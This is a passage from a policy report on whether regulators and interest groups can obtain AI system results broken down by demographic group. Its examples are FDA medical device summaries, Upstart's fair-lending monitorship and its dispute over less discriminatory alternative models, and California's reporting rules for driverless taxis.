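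The share of FDA summaries that gave results by group rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. In 2021 the FDA called for more transparency about AI devices and more attention to bias, and it published principles with Canadian and British regulators that included using representative data. Almarie and colleagues also report that the share of summaries giving the race or ethnicity of the people tested rose to 15.5% in 2024, from 3.6% in the years up to 2023.

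Walston and colleagues found no significant rise in how often journal articles reported results by group. The odds that an article did so grew by an estimated 3.9% a year, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.1% to a rise of 12.7%. Over ten years, the odds could have more than tripled or fallen by a third, so the data don't show that reporting stayed the same. Studies that received money from the product's manufacturer were about as likely to give results by group as other studies.

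### The draft guidance on AI devices

On 7 January 2025, the same day as the oximeter draft, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It covers a product's whole life, from design to monitoring after sale, and includes specific recommendations for reducing bias, according to Medical Device Developments' *FDA issues draft guidance for AI based device development*.

The draft recommends that companies test a device on data that represent its intended patients and show how it performs for relevant subgroups, such as by age, sex, race or ethnicity. It also recommends that they describe the people in the training and test data and explain known limits to users. The draft suggests a model card as one way to present this information and includes an example of a public summary with one. If companies followed that example, a patients' group could find a device's results by group without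 requesting the full application.

This guidance has moved faster than the one on oximeters. It went from the second tier for fiscal 2026 to the first for fiscal 2027, so the FDA intends to finish it by the end of September 2027, according to Taylor. The final version may differ from the draft, and the Trump administration's dislike of rules about race could affect the passages on subgroups, which will be only recommendations even if the FDA keeps them.

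### What would test a binding rule

The share of oximeter summaries that mentioned relevant terms rose about sixfold after the FDA's recommendation, and the share of AI summaries with results by group rose nearly eightfold after its 2021 call. Voluntary rules seem to have some influence, but in both cases at least three-quarters of the later summaries still lacked the information. Even a company that fully followed the 2013 guidance could learn almost nothing from two people.

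None of this shows that a binding rule would work. New York City's hiring law is binding, and few employers have published an audit. But the FDA is better placed than the city to enforce a rule, since it sees every application and can refuse clearance if the results are missing.

Congress came closer to a binding rule in December 2022, when it passed a law that requires companies to submit plans for enrolling a diverse group of participants in some device studies and late-stage drug trials. The law does not require companies to publish results by group. It also applies only to studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA issues final guidance, so any delay in the guidance postpones the requirement. In October 2026 a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Those powers would help interest groups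 only if the FDA used them to make publishing results by group a condition of clearance.

A fair test would compare devices covered by a new rule with similar devices that are not. Suppose the FDA required results by sex and age for AI radiology software from a certain date, and the share of summaries that included them rose from 20% to 90%. If the share for other radiology devices rose from 15% to 25% over the same period, the rule probably caused about 60 of the 70 percentage points of increase. Without that comparison, a study would attribute changes that were already under way to the rule.

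Researchers would also need to compare a sample of summaries with the confidential applications to learn whether companies had run new tests or published old ones. They should count how many people each group contained, because a rule that accepts two participants would repeat the mistake of 2013. They should also test the devices independently a few years later, since companies could publish every figure the FDA asked for without narrowing the gaps.

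## Credit scoring and what happens after a gap is found

American mortgage lenders have reported applicants' race and sex to the government for more than 30 years, and the public can read the data. That record shows how people respond once they can see a gap between groups. Most other lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race, so anyone comparing their approval rates by race has to infer it. Upstart, an online platform for personal loans, is in this position. Between 2020 and 2024, it let an independent monitor test its AI model for gaps and look for ways to narrow them.

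### How community groups use mortgage data

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 followed a campaign by neighbourhood groups, whose best-known leader was Gale Cincotta of Chicago. They suspected that banks took savings from their areas and lent the money elsewhere. At first the law only required banks to disclose how much they lent in each area. In 1989 Congress added applicants' race, sex and income to the required data, and anyone can now download records of most mortgage applications, including the lender's decision.

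The groups gained leverage from a second law, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977. It requires regulators to consider how well a bank serves its whole community, including poorer areas, when it seeks to merge with another. A group can object to the merger and use the mortgage data as evidence, so banks often prefer to negotiate. In 2016 KeyBank, which was buying a rival, agreed on a $16.5 billion plan for lending and investment with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition. In 2022 the coalition used the mortgage data to argue that Black borrowers' share of KeyBank's home-purchase loans had fallen, and broke off relations. KeyBank disputed the coalition's account. The coalition could use the data to check on the bank after the deal, but it had no power to make the bank change its lending.

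The data are also better at revealing a gap than at explaining it. In Boston in 1990, lenders rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Lenders objected that the figures ignored credit histories and debts, so the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected this information from them. When the bank compared similar applicants, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. Critics found errors in some of the records, but the study showed that creditworthiness could explain much of the gap, but probably not all. Today's public files contain more detail, such as applicants' debts relative to their income, but they still omit credit scores.

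### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

Congress asked the Federal Reserve in 2003 to study whether credit scores harm particular groups. The Fed's 2007 report used about 300,000 anonymous credit records from the credit bureau TransUnion. The researchers matched these with Social Security records of race, sex and age, so they rarely had to guess who belonged to which group. They ranked everyone's score from 0 to 100.

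| Group | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.0 |
| Hispanic | 38.2 |
| Black | 25.6 |

Differences in age, marital status and neighbourhood income accounted for part of the gap in credit scores between Black and white people, but much of it remained. Within every group, the scores predicted who would fall behind on payments. On average, Black borrowers fell behind somewhat more often than their scores predicted, so the scores did not understate how reliably they repaid.

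The researchers also asked whether anything in a credit record was a *proxy* for race, predicting default only because it revealed a person's race. They rebuilt a scoring model using only white people's records, so that no variable could help predict default by distinguishing one race from another. Other groups' scores barely changed. The Federal Reserve concluded that credit scores do not act as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, though some variables act partly as proxies for age.

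That conclusion leaves open whether a different score could have predicted default about as well with a smaller racial gap. Unlike Upstart's monitor, the Federal Reserve did not search for such a score, and lenders had no new duty to do so after the study.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, and partner banks use the predictions to make loans. It draws on more than 1,500 variables, including some about education, which Upstart says help people with short credit histories. Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that became the monitor, gives the history of the dispute in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of its four public reports with this title.

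In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns for people with student debt, published *Educational Redlining*. The group's researchers had asked Upstart's website for quotes on a $30,000 loan for a 24-year-old New Yorker with a degree, changing only the university. Compared with a graduate of New York University, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan, and a graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

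Upstart replied that all 26 quotes were based on one person's credit report and collected over two and a half months. It said that changes to the report and the model during that time explained about half of the differences, and that the Howard graduate did better than about half of the other invented applicants. The Center answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period it used. A test on one person's file can't show how Upstart treats Black borrowers in general, but even Upstart's explanation left about half of the differences unexplained.

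Democratic senators then questioned Upstart and five other companies about their use of educational data. Upstart said it sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by new students' admissions test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. On 30 July 2020, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, sent Upstart a demand letter. They argued that average test scores differ by race for reasons unrelated to merit, so the tiers put Black borrowers at an unjustified disadvantage.

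Upstart stopped using the test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of one such college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. This was the clearest change to the model, and Upstart made it before the monitor had tested anything. The monitor never measured whether the change helped Black applicants.

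### What the agreement promised

The three parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on 1 December 2020. It required Upstart to give the monitor access to its data, pay up to $1.75 million for the work and adopt the monitor's recommendations. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform under fair lending law while the agreement lasted.

If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue under lending law, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart keep its promise. The agreement also barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific results on any test, so readers can learn that one group's approval rate fell below the monitor's threshold, but not by how much. The groups got far better access than an outsider normally has, while the public got less information than a mortgage lender must disclose.

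### Testing for proxies

The monitor first had to estimate who belonged to each group, which introduces its own errors. It took age from dates of birth, estimated sex from first names, and estimated race from surnames and addresses. When race was uncertain, it divided the person between groups, so someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each.

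Relman Colfax's second report (2021) explains that the estimates were too unreliable to test approval gaps for American Indians, Alaska Natives and multiracial people. The third report adds that other protected groups, which would include people of particular religions, went untested for the same reason. Full access to the company's data was not enough to test for gaps affecting these groups.

A lender that uses a proxy for race risks a claim of disparate treatment. To look for proxies, the monitor trained separate models to predict an applicant's group from Upstart's variables, then compared their predictions with guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers. It used the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a group's members that a model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect model.

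| Trait | F1 score from guessing | Best F1 score using Upstart's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The variables barely helped to predict race. They helped a little more with sex, but the monitor considered the improvement too small to matter. It gave no cutoff for that judgment. When checked one at a time, none of the variables stood out as a predictor of race or sex.

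Age was different, as it often is in credit models, because a 25-year-old can't have a 30-year credit history. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the variables that best predicted age. Removing those variables made at least one of the models less accurate. This showed that they helped predict repayment among borrowers in the same age group, so they carried information beyond whether a borrower was over 62.

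The monitor concluded that no single variable was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. It could not rule out that combinations of variables acted as proxies, because a model like Upstart's internally combines variables into new ones that the tests could not examine.

### Measuring the gaps

The monitor then compared approval rates using the *adverse impact ratio*, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. New York's hiring audits use a similar ratio. If a lender approves 42% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 42/50, or 0.84. American employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 is worrying. This lender would pass that test but fail the monitor's, which used a threshold of 0.90.

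It gave two reasons for the stricter threshold. Many lenders already use 0.90 in their own tests, and a developer can change an automated model and measure the effect much more easily than an employer can redesign an interview. The gap also had to be statistically significant.

To compare prices, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all the rates, and set the threshold at 0.30. If Black borrowers paid an average of 22%, white borrowers paid 20% and the standard deviation was 8 points, the result would be 0.25, below the threshold, and the gap would pass.

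The monitor did not adjust these figures for income or credit history. Adjusting them would have assumed that the lender's existing criteria were the best available, which the monitor wanted to test. For the same reason, it did not treat a gap alone as evidence of illegal discrimination.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, while Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and people over 62 had higher ones. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. A year later, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate than their comparison group, but the ratio for Black applicants was still the only one below 0.90.

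Black, Hispanic and female borrowers also faced somewhat higher prices, though none of these gaps reached 0.30. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the announcement on the Center's website, says the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", a stronger claim than the reports make.

In *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart told National Mortgage News that the approval gap was an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality. It had a reasonable case that its model helped Black borrowers. Upstart reported to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with increases of 23% to 29% for every group tested by race, ethnicity and sex.

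But a similar percentage increase for every group leaves the ratio between their approval rates about the same. If a traditional lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, raising both rates by 27% gives 63.5% and 50.8%. More Black applicants are approved than before, but the ratio is still 0.80.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

American courts usually judge disparate impact in three steps. They first ask whether a practice puts a protected class at a disadvantage, and then whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does both, they ask whether a *less discriminatory alternative* exists, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller gap. The monitor assumed that predicting repayment was a legitimate need and went straight to searching for alternatives.

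Its software tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, leaving some out each time. It also adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. After each change it retrained the model and calculated its accuracy and the gaps between groups. The monitor would reject an alternative that:

- performed meaningfully worse than the existing model
- pushed another group's ratio below 0.90, or significantly worsened one that was already below it
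- became much less accurate for another protected group.

The 0.90 threshold helped here too. Suppose an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any loss for any group would block it, but the monitor would accept it because the ratio for women would still be well above 0.90.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two alternative models, which it calls Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where a higher score means worse predictions.

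| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so either model would have raised its immediate income. The banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the cost, and they could take their money elsewhere. The profit estimates also assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor found that all three models predicted too many defaults, so more of the extra borrowers would probably have repaid than predicted, making up part of the loss.

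The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future updates instead.

### How much accuracy a lender may lose

Upstart rejected the most important part of that method. An alternative usually scores a little worse than the existing model, which developers have already tuned to score as well as possible, so somebody has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

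The monitor based its answer on how much the existing model's score varies. Upstart divides its loan records into parts, trains the model on most of them, tests it on the rest and repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor called the range within 10 points of the average the *uncertainty interval*, and a new average would fall inside it about 68% of the time. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted that its model might perform anywhere in this range, so it could hardly say that an alternative in the same range failed to meet its needs. Model 2 was inside the interval and Model 4 was outside.

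Upstart tests both models on the same records and looks at the difference. In a hypothetical set of five tests, the existing model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 points, and an alternative is exactly five points worse each time. The existing model's average is 1,000, with a standard error of about 7. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average of 1,005 is well inside the interval around the existing model's average. Upstart would reject it because it had larger errors in all five tests.

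Upstart's comparison is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it tests both on the same easy and hard cases. Upstart also had a commercial reason to care about small differences. It sells accurate predictions to investors, and it normally replaces a model only if the new one is at least one point better, so a loss of 4.8 points could cancel the gains from several updates.

But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter, and the monitor had some evidence that this one was. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose which variables to drop. Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at predicting default alone, which suggests that using it would not have led many people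 to take loans they couldn't repay.

The monitor's interval also has a weakness, because it measures how precisely Upstart knows its model's accuracy, which depends partly on the amount of testing. With 15 test results instead of five, the interval shrinks from about 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would still just fit, but a 7-point drop would cost investors the same amount whichever interval the monitor used. A limit set in advance, such as the largest loss of profit that a lender must accept, would avoid this problem. Some lenders already do something similar by accepting any alternative whose accuracy falls by less than 5%.

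No court has settled the question for models like this one. Some judges have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while federal housing rules required only that it could serve the lender's interests. The monitor, Relman Colfax, accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. But its fourth report (2024) warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely or never adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

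### What Upstart changed

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for proxies with a method based on the monitor's, checks for gaps before every model update, and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also strengthened its limits on variables that reveal age. For example, a lender can treat every credit history longer than ten years as exactly ten years, so that this variable can't be used to tell a 50-year-old from a 75-year-old.

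Upstart also developed a new search method, in which a second model looks for disparities and sends corrections back to the first. Because of its cost, Upstart planned to use it only when a ratio fell below 0.80 or when the model overestimated a protected group's risk of default. A lender with a ratio of 0.84, as in the earlier example, would get the older search. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the new method, if it worked, whenever a ratio fell below 0.90.

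Upstart separately proposed a *special purpose credit program*, which the law allows for disadvantaged borrowers. It would have offered lower rates to some applicants based on their neighbourhood. The monitor and the two groups declined to help design or endorse it, without saying whether they thought it was a good idea.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without resolving the disagreement over accuracy. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor had not verified this, and the monitor's final report does not show that the approval gap for Black applicants had narrowed. More than three years of testing had improved Upstart's procedures and produced a model with a smaller gap, but Upstart did not have to use that model.

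### Weaker rules for lenders

The two groups had some power over Upstart because they could threaten to sue for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The CFPB has since tried to remove that threat. It proposed a new rule in November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026, in line with President Trump's order on disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has interpreted the act as not covering disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

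The CFPB bases its argument on the act's wording, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" traits such as race. The agency thinks this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). The agency also notes that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate impact claims under every discrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) reports.

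The rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with it. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015. That act does not cover most personal loans, so the change matters most for companies like Upstart.

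The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), an article by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the rule, says it practically ends such programs at for-profit lenders. Those lenders are therefore losing both a voluntary way to narrow a gap and a legal reason to do so.

States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that the senators had also questioned in 2020. The state alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had failed to test for this. Earnest agreed to test its models in the future.

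The CFPB has also cut back a plan to collect data on small-business loans. FBT Gibbons' *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule, Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders* explains that in 2010 Congress required lenders to report on applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities, partly to help enforce fair lending law. The agency finished a rule in 2023, delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026.

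Under the new version of the CFPB's small business lending rule, lenders start collecting data in January 2028 and report them in 2029. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* lists what they no longer have to report, including prices, reasons for rejection and detailed categories of race and ethnicity. A group representing Vietnamese-American business owners, for instance, would probably find its members counted only as Asian.

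The rule covers lenders that make at least 1,000 small-business loans a year, up from 100 in the 2023 version. The CFPB will decide what to publish only after collecting at least a year of data, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. So 16 years after Congress asked for the data, how much of it interest groups will be able to see is still uncertain.

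The CFPB defends this as an "incremental approach" and compares it with mortgage disclosure, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Finalizes Revised 1071 Rule* (2026). The comparison has some merit, since the mortgage data did not include applicants' race for the first 15 years. But the data were public from the start, so community groups learned how to use them and what to ask for next.

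### What would settle the question

Neither mortgage lending nor Upstart's case can show whether disclosure alone is enough. Mortgage lenders have had to publish their data, but they have also faced reinvestment rules and disparate impact claims, so any improvement could have come from the laws rather than the publicity. Upstart never had to publish its approval ratios, so nobody could test whether publicity would have changed its decision about Model 2.

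A first step would be to extend mortgage-style reporting to personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans. Upstart, the two groups and the monitor all recommended this in 2024. Regulators could then introduce the duties in stages. Some lenders would only have to publish their approval ratios. Others, chosen at random from lenders of similar size, would also have to search for alternatives and adopt any that cost less than a fixed share of expected profit.

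Suppose both sets of lenders start with an average ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If both reach about 0.91 after three years, disclosure was enough. If the first set stays at 0.85 while the second reaches 0.91, the duty to act caused the increase. Researchers would have to check that lenders hadn't raised their ratios by discouraging weaker applicants from applying. A lender that advertises only to Black people with excellent credit can improve its ratio without lending to anyone new.

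They should also follow the additional borrowers for several years. If these borrowers repay about as often as the others, the old models were rejecting good customers. If many default, narrowing the gap in approvals will have left some of them with debts they can't pay and damaged credit records.

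## Self-driving cars and reporting as a condition of a permit

The FDA only recommended that device makers report results by group, and Upstart could reject its monitor's advice. But a company needs permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California, and either can later withdraw it. These agencies should therefore be better able than most regulators to make companies produce results by group. Their rules require detailed trip records, but not figures on whether the cars detect children or wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians.

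### Two permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's self-driving cars may use public roads. It also approves the places and conditions in which they may drive, such as particular cities, types of road, speeds and weather. To carry passengers, the company then needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses charter vehicles with human drivers. A company whose DMV permit is suspended automatically loses the CPUC's permission too.

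The CPUC runs a pilot programme, in which companies carry passengers for free, and a deployment programme, in which they can charge. Waymo, a sister company of Google, is by far the largest operator. By September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators.

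Before a company can charge for driverless rides, it must give the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) a passenger safety plan that explains how passengers will find the right car, get in and out safely, and contact the company during a ride. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's latest expansion, notes that these measures must be accessible to passengers with limited mobility, vision impairments or other disabilities. A plan that ignored disabled passengers would therefore give the CPUC a reason to refuse approval. But the rule requires only a description of the procedures, not results from testing them with disabled people.

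### Trip data by neighbourhood

The CPUC set its rules for paid service in November 2020 with four goals: protecting passengers, bringing the benefits of the technology to all of California's communities, improving transport for disadvantaged and low-income communities, and reducing pollution. To check progress, it required companies to report every quarter on their trips (including wheelchair-accessible ones), their service to disadvantaged communities, and their contact with groups that represent those communities and disabled people.

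The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes deployment data in which each trip has its own row, with the time, the zip code and census tract, the miles driven and whether the vehicle was wheelchair-accessible. Unfulfilled trips get a row as well, so a constituency could use the reports to see if a company completed 95% of requests in one neighbourhood and 70% in another. A list of completed trips alone would not show that gap.

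However, these figures describe places and only loosely describe people. Even if half of a tract's residents are Black, white visitors to a concert hall may take most of its trips. California officially identifies disadvantaged communities by ranking tracts on pollution, poverty and health, without counting race. The reports could therefore show that a company neglects a poor district, but not that it serves Black passengers worse than their white neighbours.

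The wheelchair field has a similar limit because it describes the vehicle, not the passenger. A person who folds up a wheelchair and rides in an ordinary car looks like any other customer in the data. The data also omit people who never request a ride, such as those who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle when the app offers none. Waymo has offered wheelchair users vans with human drivers, supplied by partner companies, but counting those rides doesn't show whether a driverless car can serve a wheelchair user.

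### What changed in 2024

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) revised its reporting rules in November 2024, mainly because driverless cars had been blocking traffic, buses and fire engines. Companies used to report only quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints, but now have to report each incident with its time and place. Complaints about accessibility and wheelchair access each have their own category, so the CPUC can see where disabled passengers have problems.

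Companies must also report every *stoppage event*, when a car stops for two minutes or more and cannot continue without outside help. They must state whether the car blocked a crosswalk or a curb ramp, the slope that wheelchair users need to get on and off the pavement. A disability group could use these reports to count how often stranded cars block its members' way. But the definition excludes ordinary pickups and drop-offs, so a car that stops across a ramp to let a passenger out will appear in the reports only if the stop leads to another reportable incident, such as a complaint or a citation.

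The CPUC concluded that the trip data would let it evaluate disabled people's access and check whether companies operate without discrimination, but it did neither in the decision. It reported that driverless passenger mileage had grown from under 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022 to more than two million in the quarter ending in May 2024, but did not give waiting times or the number of wheelchair-accessible trips. Waymo argued that companies should be able to present evidence before the CPUC reached any findings on disabled access. The CPUC agreed, and said that its staff could investigate.

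The public may see less of the data than the CPUC does. Waymo and its rival Cruise claimed confidentiality for some of their deployment data on trips, incidents, complaints and charging. The CPUC put off ruling on these claims and did not say what share of the data they covered. No company had claimed confidentiality for its pilot reports, which are fully public and include total wheelchair-accessible rides and waiting times. Under the 2024 revision, a pilot company with more than 300 trips in a quarter has to file the more detailed deployment reports. The CPUC will get more data from these companies, but the public could see less than before if they also claim confidentiality.

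California already collects better figures on wheelchair access from ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. A 2018 state law makes them pay a small fee on each trip to fund accessible transport. They can keep some of the money if they spend it on wheelchair-accessible service, but they must then report how many of these rides they completed and how quickly the vehicles arrived. The law doesn't cover Waymo, because the CPUC classes it as a charter carrier rather than a ride-hailing company. Since the definitions already exist, a wheelchair users' group could ask the CPUC to require the same figures from Waymo and publish them.

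### Blind passengers and wheelchair users

When Waymo applied in January 2026 to expand to more of California and add a new vehicle, the Ojai, 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support. They included the National Federation of the Blind of California, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the Foundation Fighting Blindness. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's summary, the supporters generally expected fewer crashes and better transport for disabled people, among other benefits.

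Blind people have good reason to want the service quickly. They cannot drive, and human drivers sometimes refuse to take guide dogs, which led the National Federation of the Blind to sue Uber in 2014. A driverless car has no driver who could refuse. Waymo's updated safety plan also lets passengers sound the car's horn to find it, which should help someone who cannot see it. The national Federation wants companies to test hiring software with blind people before they deploy it, which is consistent with wanting driverless cars soon. Bad hiring software shuts blind people out of jobs they could otherwise get, while a delay to driverless cars keeps them dependent on other people's driving.

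Someone who cannot leave their wheelchair cannot use a car without a ramp, however well it drives. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that an activist accused the company of breaking accessibility law with its Nevada launch, and that Waymo said it planned to comply. *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) reports that disabled people in London raised concerns about safety and access before trials there, and called driverless taxis a diversion from making public transport accessible. Because blind passengers and wheelchair users have such different needs, a regulator would have to ask for separate figures on each group.

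The two protests against Waymo's expansion came from San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi committee. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses, trams and *paratransit*, the door-to-door service for disabled people who cannot use ordinary buses. It also wanted local governments to have a say. CPUC staff rejected both protests because an objector at this stage may not reopen policies the CPUC has already settled. If a disability group had objected to the lack of published waiting times, staff would probably have rejected its protest for the same reason. The group would have to ask for a change in the general rules.

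### San Francisco and the companies

San Francisco's transport agencies pressed hardest for more data in the debate before the 2024 revision. They wanted monthly reports, past records of unplanned stops, and a ruling in advance on what companies could keep confidential. They thought precise incident locations and licence plates should be public. Taxi drivers supported them and pointed out that publishing a driverless car's location doesn't invade a driver's privacy.

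The companies replied that detailed reporting would be a burden, particularly for firms still testing. Waymo and an industry association also warned that the public could misread data on routine stops. This concern is reasonable, because a company that makes 100 times as many trips as its rival may have 50 times as many stoppages and still be twice as reliable. But publishing the number of trips alongside the stoppages would solve this. The CPUC called the concern premature and required quarterly reports, which were less frequent than San Francisco wanted but more detailed than the companies wanted.

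Both sides mostly argued about traffic and public safety. Even San Francisco, the strongest advocate for disclosure, had little reason to ask for figures by age or disability, because it did not need them to show that a stalled car was blocking a fire engine.

### The rulemaking of 2025 and 2026

The CPUC opened a new proceeding in August 2025 to settle the remaining questions. In its announcement, the commission promised "safe, equitable, and transparent deployment" and invited views on accessibility (California Public Utilities Commission, 2025). But the topics it listed were partnerships with other carriers, privately owned self-driving cars, shared rides, airports, driver assistance and children travelling alone. The headings in its draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* also include nothing on wheelchair access or trip data by group.

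The draft also has a heading "No Intervenor Compensation". In cases about electricity, gas, water and telephones, the CPUC can make utilities pay the costs of public interest groups that contribute usefully. No such compensation is available in this proceeding, so a wheelchair users' group that wants to take part has to pay its own lawyers, while Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox can easily afford theirs.

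The first set of new rules appeared as a proposed decision on 4 September 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) would:

- let staff grant some routine exemptions without a vote of the commissioners
- set out how a company recovers its CPUC permission after a suspension
- make maps and other details of operating areas public in more of the programmes
- allow driverless pilot services at airports that consent
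- require updated paperwork when a company adds a new type of vehicle.

None of these would require results by group or new figures on accessibility. The maps would help a little, because residents could check whether a company serves their district. A new type of vehicle in a driverless service would also need an updated safety plan, which gives the CPUC another chance to ask how disabled passengers will use it.

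The commissioners could have voted on the proposal as early as 8 October, but they were still adopting new rules at the end of that month, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Ride-hailing drivers and local officials had just rallied outside a CPUC meeting to demand more local control.

Children may become the first group with their own reporting rules. Current rules bar under-18s from riding alone in driverless cars, and the CPUC has deferred a decision on whether to allow it. When the CPUC revised its rules for ride-hailing companies that carry unaccompanied children, it added requirements for data reporting and for live tracking by parents. It suggested in the draft order that many of those rules could also suit driverless cars.

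### Crash reports and types of pedestrian

All of these trip records concern people who choose to use the service. Pedestrians, including children crossing the road, cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer company. The DMV is responsible for their safety because it regulates how safely the cars drive.

The DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report crashes under every type of permit, in the federal government's format, and must keep doing so even if the federal requirement ends. They must also report total mileage, system failures, and cars that stop in traffic and need a human to drive them away. The California State Assembly's account of these reports lists no breakdown by pedestrians' age, skin tone or disability.

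The 2021 federal crash-reporting order doesn't fill the gap. Its form separates pedestrians from cyclists but has no box for a pedestrian's age or use of a wheelchair. A company may mention these in its written description of a crash, but it can ask the government to keep that description confidential. Federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the coded fields alone aren't enough to identify every crash involving a child.

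California's new reports on hard braking come closest to what a constituency might want, because they must include the type of object that made the car brake. But the requirement covers only cars with a testing permit, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes most streets outside schools. The reports would also leave out any pedestrian the software failed to detect, because the car wouldn't brake for them.

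| | Passenger service data | Road safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CPUC | DMV and the federal government |
| People concerned | Passengers | Everyone on the road |
| Main contents | Trips, complaints, stoppages | Crashes, immobilised cars, system failures |
| Closest thing to results by group | Trips by census tract and by wheelchair-accessible vehicle | Crashes with pedestrians of any kind |

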